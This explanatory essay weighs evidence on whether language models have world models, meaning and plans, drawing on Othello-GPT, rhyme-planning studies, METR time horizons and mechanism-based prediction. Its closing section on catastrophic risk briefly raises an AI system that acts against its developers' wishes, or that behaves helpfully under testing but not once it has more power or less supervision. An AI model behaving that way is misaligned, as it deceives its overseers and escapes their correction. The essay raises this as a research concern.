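Marcus doubts that language models have world models. He defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of a set of entities. A video game has one that stores where each character is and what they are carrying, and the chess program Stockfish has one that stores the piece on each square. Marcus says nobody can point to the part of a language model that holds all its information about a particular person. He calls the Othello work the only solid result he has seen against his view,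 but he still describes its world model as "alleged".

Marcus's main example is chess, where chatbots ought to do well, since their training text includes the rules and probably millions of games. In the opening, a model can get by on common sequences. There are only 20 possible positions after White's first move, but there are billions by the middle of the game, which is where Marcus says models go wrong. ChatGPT correctly told him that a queen can't jump over a knight, but it made that move in a game a reader sent him. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist in France, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and got it to play illegal moves after as few as four moves. In one game, o3 tried to capture with a pawn that was shielding its own king from the black queen.

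Marcus also played tic-tac-toe against Grok 3, with y and z in place of X and O. He won in four moves. Grok didn't detect the win and kept playing.

One of his claims was already out of date. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had systematically derived a world model from a network in a more complicated game than Othello, but Adam Karvonen had decoded the board from a model trained on chess the year before. So a language model can learn to track a chessboard, although a general chatbot may not, since chess is a tiny part of its training.

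Illegal moves also don't prove that a model has no internal record of the board. If its record were good enough to give a legal move 99% of the time, it would still make at least one illegal move in about a third of games in which it makes 40 moves, since 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ is about 0.33. Or the record might be correct and the model might fail to use it. In a footnote, Marcus cites a study by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt which argues that models can encode simple facts faithfully but fail to decode them faithfully. He suspects that the encoding also breaks down when there are many facts.

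Researchers could find out which of these is happening with a test Millière and Buckner describe, which starts from a model's errors. When a chatbot tries to move the pinned pawn, researchers could use a probe to read the board from its activations. If the probe shows a board on which the move would be legal, and correcting that board inside the model makes it choose a legal move, then the model's record of the position was wrong. If the probe shows the true position, the model had the information and didn't use it. Either way, Marcus would be right that people can't rely on its chess.

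All his examples come from models of mid-2025 or earlier, so they don't show how the models of late 2026 play. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* treats his position as a falsifiable claim, and reports that he once gave about a 90% chance that current approaches will fail to scale to human-level general AI. It says that progress has made some of his arguments obsolete, and that models now reason at the level of human experts or geniuses in research mathematics. Reasoning at that level is hard to reconcile with his statement that everything language models do is "mimicry". It is weaker evidence about internal records, because a model working on a proof can refer back to the steps it has written down.

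The same problem would affect new chess tests. A model with access to a programming tool can write a short program that stores the board, and then the program has the world model. A test of Marcus's claim would have to make the model play from the list of moves alone, without using tools or writing out the position.

He has a point about the evidence from full-sized models, which covers one or two facts at a time, such as an unnamed state, the number of characters in a line or a coming rhyme. None of these experiments shows a chatbot tracking dozens of changing facts through a long text. Othello-GPT tracks 64 squares, but only for the game of Othello.

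### "Structure inside a model is not meaning"

Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller made this argument with a story about an octopus in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*. *You Are Not a Parrot*, Weil's 2023 magazine profile of Bender, introduced it to a wider audience.

Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

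Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which lies outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form has nothing from which to learn that relation. In lecture slides, Bender makes the related point that babies need interaction to learn a language and don't learn one from television or radio alone.

Li's crow is in much the same position as the octopus, because it hears the moves but never sees the board. The Othello experiments show that a sequence of symbols can contain enough structure to reconstruct the situation behind it. But nothing in Othello-GPT links its record of the board to actual discs. The researchers supplied that link by labelling the positions for their probes. A game with the same structure but different names would have produced much the same record, as *MetaOthello* found with its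 scrambled copy. Bender and Koller could accept all of this and keep their conclusion.

Their story also predicts that the octopus will fail in an emergency it hasn't met before. This prediction can be tested, and it has held up poorly. Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, partly because their training text contains far more about both than two people would send through a cable. This success doesn't refute the definition of meaning, but it removes the practical failure that made the story persuasive.

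Philosophers disagree about the definition. Millière and Buckner describe an alternative based on the work of Saul Kripke, who argued that a name refers to someone through a chain of use going back to the original naming. A speaker can therefore refer to a person while knowing almost nothing about them. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a language model's words might refer in the same way, because the model learned them from people whose words already referred to things. But Kripke required speakers to intend to use a name as others had before them, and it isn't clear that a model can intend anything.

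Piantadosi and Hill instead argue that a concept gets its meaning from its connections to other concepts. They point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful even though none exist. But Ned Block, who helped develop this kind of theory, also required connections to perception and action, which a model trained only on text doesn't have in any straightforward sense.

Findings from inside a model matter to only some of these theories. They make no difference to Bender and Koller's. If Kripke's account extends to language models, their words could refer even if the models contained only a table of word counts. But if meaning consists in connections between concepts, findings about which connections a model has and uses matter a great deal.

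Bender and Hanna go further in *The AI Con* (2025). According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, they consider it fundamentally confused to apply words such as "understanding", "reasoning" and "belief" to language models at all, and call the models "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete". The experiments count against that phrase only if it means the models contain nothing but word statistics.

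Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as a grasp of connections and divide it into three kinds. Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of one thing, as when a single feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. State-of-the-world understanding connects such concepts into facts and can track changes in those facts. Beckmann and Queloz's main example of this kind is Othello-GPT. Principled understanding replaces many memorised facts with a rule that produces them.

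Their example of the last kind is a one-layer network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 positions, from 0 to 112. On this clock 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than a full turn. At first the network memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new examples rose to almost 100%. Training penalised large weights, which favours compact methods over large stores of memorised answers.

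The researchers found that the network had learned to treat numbers as angles. To add a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score that is roughly

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where k takes five different values. For the correct answer, every cosine is 1. With k = 1 alone, the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998, so the network could hardly tell it from 13. With k = 40, to take another value for illustration, 14 would score −0.61, but 30 would score 0.99. Adding up several values of k leaves only the correct answer with a high total. This is a general method, and it works for sums the network has never been given.

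Beckmann and Queloz also consider a reviewer's objection. A climate model has no variable for jet streams, and nobody would say that it understands them, even though an expert can find them in its simulated winds. The reviewer asks why we should then say that Othello-GPT understands the board. Beckmann and Queloz answer that a linear probe can read the board from the model's activations, that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, and that editing those activations changes the model's moves.

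The last point doesn't separate Othello-GPT from a climate model, because changing the winds in the climate model's jet stream would change its forecast as well. Millière and Buckner offer a better test, which is that a state represents something only if it has the function of doing so, and so can also get it wrong. Training can give a state this function by keeping it because it helps with the task. Othello-GPT's record of the board plausibly got its function this way, but the climate model's jet stream didn't. That is a good reason to say that Othello-GPT represents the board. Whether it understands the game still depends on how strictly we define "understand".

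Beckmann and Queloz's conclusion also gives sceptics some support. They describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel with little central control, some of them general and some very crude. For example, researchers have found a circuit that processes the logical form of an argument, but parts of the model that respond to the argument's content can override that circuit. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits.

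People make the same kind of error, but Beckmann and Queloz think people can also notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle, and that this is a large part of why we trust someone who understands a subject. A model's correct answer is weaker evidence, because it might come from the general circuit or from a collection of shortcuts. So even if we credit language models with understanding, we have less reason to trust their answers than those of a person who understands the subject.

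### "'Plan' and 'think' say more than the experiments show"

In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object to describing AI systems in human terms. They write that such a system doesn't answer questions or even make "mistakes", and that such words can hide the limitations of what they call probabilistic automation. *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"*, a paper on the language of AI research, uses the term "glosslighting" for a related practice, in which researchers give a familiar word a narrow technical definition, benefit from its ordinary associations, and fall back on the definition when challenged.

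"Planning" could easily work this way, since most readers will take it to mean more than it does in studies of language models. The rhyme result can do without the word:

*Before Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs the second line of a couplet, its activations at the line break sometimes contain patterns associated with particular words that could end the line. Changing these patterns changes the last word, and also some of the earlier words, so that they suit the new ending.*

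This version keeps everything the researchers tested. It leaves out several things that people normally associate with having a plan.

| What "plan" suggests about a person | What the rhyme experiments found |
|---|---|
| They have a goal before they start | Candidate words were active at the line break in about half of the poems |
| They choose steps that lead to it | The features for "rabbit" helped to produce "like" |
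| They weigh alternatives | "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active, but there is no evidence that Claude compared them |
| They change the plan if it fails | Claude wrote towards "habit" when researchers suppressed "rabbit", which was an artificial change |
| They can say what the plan is | Not tested for rhymes; Claude described its own method of addition wrongly |

The first two are the evidence against the idea that a model never looks beyond the next word, and both remain in the neutral wording. So the objection doesn't weaken the finding, but it does apply to accounts that added the rest, such as The Decoder's "deliberate planning". It also applies to Anthropic's announcement, where Anthropic wrote that Claude "recognized" a dangerous request well before it could "gracefully" change the subject. That wording describes the order of events in a network as if it were a person's behaviour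 in an awkward conversation.

Neutral wording can also leave out too much. For example, "writes lines that rhyme" describes Claude, but it would equally describe a model that looked for a rhyme only at the last word. "Plan" at least indicates that the ending influences what comes before it.

The sceptics' vocabulary isn't neutral either. *In defense of stochastic parrots* describes the model as making guesses, taking notes and squawking. According to the comment on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Margaret Mitchell now defends the phrase "stochastic parrot" partly as protection against "anthropomorphic traps", in which people come to see AI as human. The commenter shares the concern but doubts that this was the phrase's original purpose.

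Banning the word "mistake" would cause trouble for other sceptics, because Marcus's case consists largely of mistakes made by models, and Millière and Buckner's test for a faulty internal record requires calling the record wrong. One could say "a move that breaks the rules" instead, but a chess opponent would still call it a mistake. Evidence can show which of a word's usual implications hold in a particular case (about two out of five for "plan"), but it can't settle which words people should use.

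### "The company was studying its own closed model"

Lindsey and colleagues all worked at Anthropic, which sells the model they studied and doesn't release its weights. No prominent critic seems to have cited this commercial interest against the rhyme result, but the general objection that companies benefit from hype about AI is common. The paper on glosslighting argues that human-sounding terms for AI contribute to hype and help attract investment. A review of *The AI Con* in Inside Story reports that Bender and Hanna even regard some warnings that AI could wipe out humanity as another way to promote the technology.

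If sceptics treat both a company's praise for its models and its warnings about them as marketing, nothing the company publishes could count against their suspicion. A commercial interest is a good reason to check a result but doesn't make it false, so the important question is how much of the result outsiders can check.

Outsiders can check a fair amount of the method. Anthropic published a detailed description of how it builds attribution graphs, and researchers have since used such graphs on open models. It also published less favourable figures, including how often it found no planned word. But outsiders can't repeat the edits on Claude 3.5 Haiku with new couplets, or tell how many experiments the company ran and left out.

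The Othello finding doesn't have this problem. Nobody sells Othello-GPT, and several teams have examined the same trained network, including some that were looking for faults in the original work. They also found a record of the board inside it.

Without Anthropic's published work on Claude, a reader would still have that record and the rhyme sounds that outside researchers found in Gemma 3 27B, but would lose the evidence that a model selects a particular word before it starts the line. Anthropic could make that evidence much stronger by letting an outside team choose the couplets and run the edits on them.

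## What can such findings show about what a model can do?

Anthropic's findings about Claude undermine a popular argument that no language model can write good software or prove a new theorem. But even if outside researchers confirmed everything Anthropic has reported, we would still have to give a model these tasks to find out whether it can do them.

### The dismissive argument, premise by premise

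Let X be whatever a critic thinks language models cannot do, such as planning, making discoveries or replacing an office worker. The argument is then:

1. A language model only predicts the next word.
2. Nothing that only predicts the next word can do X.
3. Therefore, a language model cannot do X.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true and "only" means the same thing in each. If "only" describes the output, premise 1 is true, since the model produces nothing but one token after another. But premise 2 then covers every possible system that writes this way, whatever happens inside it, and nobody has shown that it holds for all of them.

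"Only" could also describe the inside, meaning that the model contains nothing except statistics about which words follow which. Premise 2 is then easier to believe, but premise 1 is false of models in which researchers have found a representation of a game board or a character count. The argument sounds convincing because people accept premise 1 as a statement about the output and premise 2 as a statement about the inside.

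If "only" describes the output in both premises, premise 2 has counterexamples for at least two values of X. One is keeping track of a situation that the text never describes. Othello-GPT tracks the board, although it was trained only to predict the next move and outputs only move probabilities. The other is preparing a later word and using it to choose the words before it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit". Othello-GPT is the clearer counterexample, because Claude also went through other kinds of training.

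Both cases remove a common reason for believing premise 2. A critic who says a next-word predictor can't write a long proof because it can't look ahead or keep track of anything now needs a different reason. But neither case is a counterexample when X is proving theorems or running a company.

*Against LLM reductionism* describes a thought experiment in which a hundred thousand isolated chimpanzees have to guess the next word of texts from the internet. Only the best 1% of each generation breed, and this continues for a trillion years. Its author speculates that the chimpanzees would start with tricks such as always guessing "the" and end up with something hard to distinguish from knowledge and reasoning, because both help with guessing words. The author doesn't know whether such a creature could use its skills outside the guessing game.

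The story is not evidence about real models, because its author decides how it turns out. But premise 2 implies that no amount of selection for word prediction could produce X, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that in advance.

### "Can", "how often" and "how well"

One planned rhyme is enough to refute the claim that a language model never looks beyond the next word, just as one runner who finishes a mile in under four minutes refutes the claim that nobody can. This holds even though Anthropic found planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. But one example doesn't show that many models plan ahead, or that the model it came from does so regularly.

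A success is good evidence of what a model can do only if it is hard to achieve by luck. One correct answer to a multiple-choice question with four options is weak evidence, because guessing works a quarter of the time. Guessing would almost never produce a correct proof of an open mathematical problem, so such a proof is much stronger evidence.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid about 2n. A carefully scaled grid gives

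n^(1 + C / log log n)

where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and according to Smithsonian Magazine, most mathematicians assumed for the next 80 years that he was right.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal general-purpose models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. This is small, but a fixed excess in the exponent eventually becomes larger than one that shrinks to zero. Outside mathematicians checked the model's proof, which uses tools from algebraic number theory that specialists knew well but hadn't expected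 to matter for this problem.

The model can't have copied the answer from its training text, because nobody had found it and the prevailing belief was that it didn't exist. The model may only have recombined known tools, but people do the same in most proofs. If recombination can settle an 80-year-old question, describing the model's work that way doesn't set much of a limit on what it can do.

The proof shows that a language model can do original mathematics, but not how often it succeeds. OpenAI had given the model a collection of Erdős's problems and announced the solution to only this one. It later measured how often its models solve this problem with different amounts of computing.

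For software, the evaluation group METR measures how often models succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and their times measure how hard each task is. METR then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its results, roughly

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

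where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is h, the task length at which its chance is one half.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), horizons doubled every four months in METR's original plot, and an update in November added much longer tasks. That update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes abilities that are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. If X is "do a piece of programming that would take a professional two hours", the conclusion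 of the dismissive argument was already false in 2025, and showing this did not require probes.

A time horizon summarizes results that vary widely, even among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The steps on the scale aren't equal either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than 2-minute tasks. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

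Models do worse on tasks where success is harder to check. Newsroom America says that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Everyday work is messier than METR's tasks, too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR warns that its tasks are unusually self-contained, and that its times are closer to how long a new hire would take than to how long someone who knows the project would.

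These are good arguments against exaggerated claims about AI, and none of them depends on how a model produces its output. Neither does a complaint from the reader who told Kelsey Piper in The Argument that every language model is a next-token predictor. The reader had asked a Claude model to add a major feature to a project, and some of the bugs took so long to track down that the reader saved no time. That is one person's experience with an older model, but unlike the remark about prediction, it is evidence of what a model can do.

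### The same behaviour from a different machine

Results like these leave open how a model does what it does. *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) retells an extreme case that Ned Block described in 1981. Suppose conversations have a maximum length and only finitely many sensible sentences can come next at each point. A programmer could then, in principle, store a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation. A machine that looked up these replies could talk about anything, but Block held that it would have no intelligence at all.

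Beckmann and Queloz observe that the sceptical picture in effect treats language models as real-world approximations of Block's machine. But that machine is an awkward example for showing that models lack abilities, because it contains only stored text and yet could write anything an intelligent person could write within the length limit. So even the more plausible version of premise 2, the one about the inside, is false in principle if X consists of producing text.

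The machine would be too large to build, as would a literal table of word counts. If a person could say only 1,000 different things at each turn, a 20-turn conversation would need about 10⁶⁰ stored replies, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. A real language model must therefore compute its answers, whether with crude rules or good ones.

Careful tests of behaviour can narrow this down further. About a century ago, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping his hoof fourteen times for 7 × 2. Investigators tested him with and without a crowd, with blinkers on and off, and with different questioners. His success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer, because he was responding to cues that people gave unintentionally.

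*Against LLM reductionism* describes a similar check on a version of Google's PaLM model that solved about half of a set of hard maths problems. The researchers took the 100 problems it did best on and found no trace of them in its training data. When they changed the wording and the numbers, the model did just as well. This is evidence against the model having memorised the answers, but it doesn't show how the model solved the problems.

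In a 2023 study, Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 many tasks, some based on psychological tests, and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. Grzankowski responds that such tests cannot show that a model is intelligent. When a child passes one, he argues, we can infer that the child is thinking, partly because we know that children's brains resemble those of adults. We have no such background knowledge about a language model, and its performance might be mimicry because it was trained on much of the internet. To find out, researchers have to look at the process inside the model.

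He is right that passing a test made for people means less when a machine does it. But his argument is about whether a process counts as intelligent, and GPT-4 could do the tasks it did either way. An employer who wants a spreadsheet fixed may have no reason to care whether the process that fixes it is intelligent.

### Predicting what happens in unfamiliar situations

The employer should care about the model's method if the next spreadsheet is unlike any the model has handled before. Nobody can test every situation in advance, so it would help to know whether the method will still work in a new one.

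One of Grzankowski's own examples is a sentence in which John and Mary have gone shopping and John hands some milk to a person still to be named. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes it with "Mary". Researchers traced the calculation and found that the model finds the names, discards any that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left. This method is simpler than working out who is giving and who is receiving, which the model appears to do. Grzankowski concludes that the process is a "dumb" one.

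Finding this method inside the model also lets us predict some of its mistakes before we see them. For example, in the text "John and Mary went to the shops. John was thirsty, so she gave the milk to", the right answer is John, but the method gives Mary, because John appears twice.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether this kind of prediction works. They used five tasks, mainly with the open model Llama 3 8B Instruct, and changed details that shouldn't affect the answer. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two other prices, and the researchers replaced the dollar signs with lira signs. Such changes made the model less accurate, and the researchers tried to predict which of its answers were wrong.

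Their best method checks whether the model is still using the mechanism that works on familiar examples. In the task about John and Mary, a key step is determining whether the answer is the first or second name. The researchers find the part of the activations that carries this information, copy it from the run on an unfamiliar sentence, and insert it into runs on familiar sentences with other names. If the model gave the second name for the unfamiliar sentence, and the inserted activations make it give the second name for the familiar sentences too, the step seems intact, and the researchers predict that the answer for the unfamiliar sentence was right.

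They compared this with two alternatives. One measures confidence, using the probability the model gives to its own answer. The other is an ordinary probe at the last token of the prompt, trained to separate right answers from wrong ones without regard to how the model solves the task. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level. The table covers five of the ten changes and uses the best-scoring version of the confidence and mechanism methods.

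| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Model's confidence | Ordinary probe | Known mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Two names, different language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
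| Following an instruction, longer text | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Checking the mechanism the model uses helped most when conditions changed, giving the best predictions for eight of the ten changes. Its advantage was much smaller on familiar inputs, and in some tasks the ordinary probe did as well or better.

This is the best evidence that looking inside a model can contribute to a dispute about ability, but it has limits. Someone must already know roughly how the model does the task. The advantage was smaller for exam questions, where the researchers understood little beyond the multiple-choice format. The changes were also mild variations on tasks the model could already do, such as a new currency sign, which is very different from a new kind of job. Huang and colleagues still had to check the model's answers to find out whether the predictions were right.

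### From a line of verse to a long-term goal

The rhyme finding is poor evidence that models pursue goals over weeks or months. The rabbit plan covered seven words, helped finish a couplet that someone else had started, and had no use after the line ended. A long-term goal would have to survive interruptions and obstacles, and guide choices in many different tasks.

A model also wouldn't need to plan like this inside its activations to pursue a goal for a long time, because an agent can write its plan down as text and reread it at every step. So a model's skill at planning rhymes may not show whether it can carry out a long project.

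METR's results are more relevant, because a model that succeeds at one of its long tasks has kept working towards a result through many steps. A typical long task is something like debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. But METR points out that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can act on its own. The tasks also come with clear instructions, so success shows that a model can pursue a goal it has been given. To learn whether it would pursue one nobody gave it, researchers have to observe what it does when its instructions leave room for that.

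### From local rules to a ceiling

The narrow rules inside Othello-GPT don't show that language models must soon reach a limit. Those rules produce a legal move more than 99.9% of the time. Block's machine has only narrow rules, one for each conversation, yet it can produce any text within its length limit. Narrow rules are a reason to expect failures in cases that none of them covers, but what a system can do also depends on how many rules it has and how well they combine.

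The rules a model uses can also change during training. The small network that learned addition on a clock first memorised its examples and later switched to a general method. Beckmann and Queloz say that such a switch typically makes the network simpler inside, as if it had discarded its stored answers. They recommend asking which mechanism handles a given task, rather than how sophisticated language models are in general.

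### What follows for catastrophic risk?

Some researchers warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for example by acting against human interests in ways that people can't stop. "It just predicts the next word" is a popular reason to ignore them. Suppose someone is certain that there is no danger if the reductive claim is true. Let c be their confidence in the claim, and r the probability they would give to a catastrophe if it is false. Their overall estimate of the risk is then

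c × 0 + (1 − c) × r = (1 − c) × r

With c at 90% and r at 5%, the estimate is 0.5%. It rises to 5% if the person abandons the claim completely because of the findings. With r at 0.1%, the same change raises the estimate from 0.01% to 0.1%. Both estimates increase tenfold, but neither can exceed r, and a finding about a game board or a rhyme gives hardly any information about r.

However, the zero in the formula was never justified. If a program written by a model can break into a hospital's computers, it does the same damage whether the model understands hospitals or only combines statistics about words.

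A low estimate of r needs as much support as a high one. Both require knowing what harm AI systems can do, whether the systems would act against their users' or developers' wishes, and whether anyone would notice and stop them in time. Evidence about behaviour bears on all three questions, as does how fast time horizons are growing.

Looking inside models may be most useful for working out their aims. Grzankowski imagines two mortgage models that reject exactly the same applicants. One represents each applicant's ethnicity and uses it. The other uses an odd, financially irrelevant property that has coincided with ethnicity in every case so far. Nobody could distinguish the models using a record of their decisions, but they would treat a future applicant differently if the property stopped coinciding with ethnicity. Likewise, an AI system might be helpful in every test for any of several reasons,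 some of which would stop applying once it had more power or less supervision.
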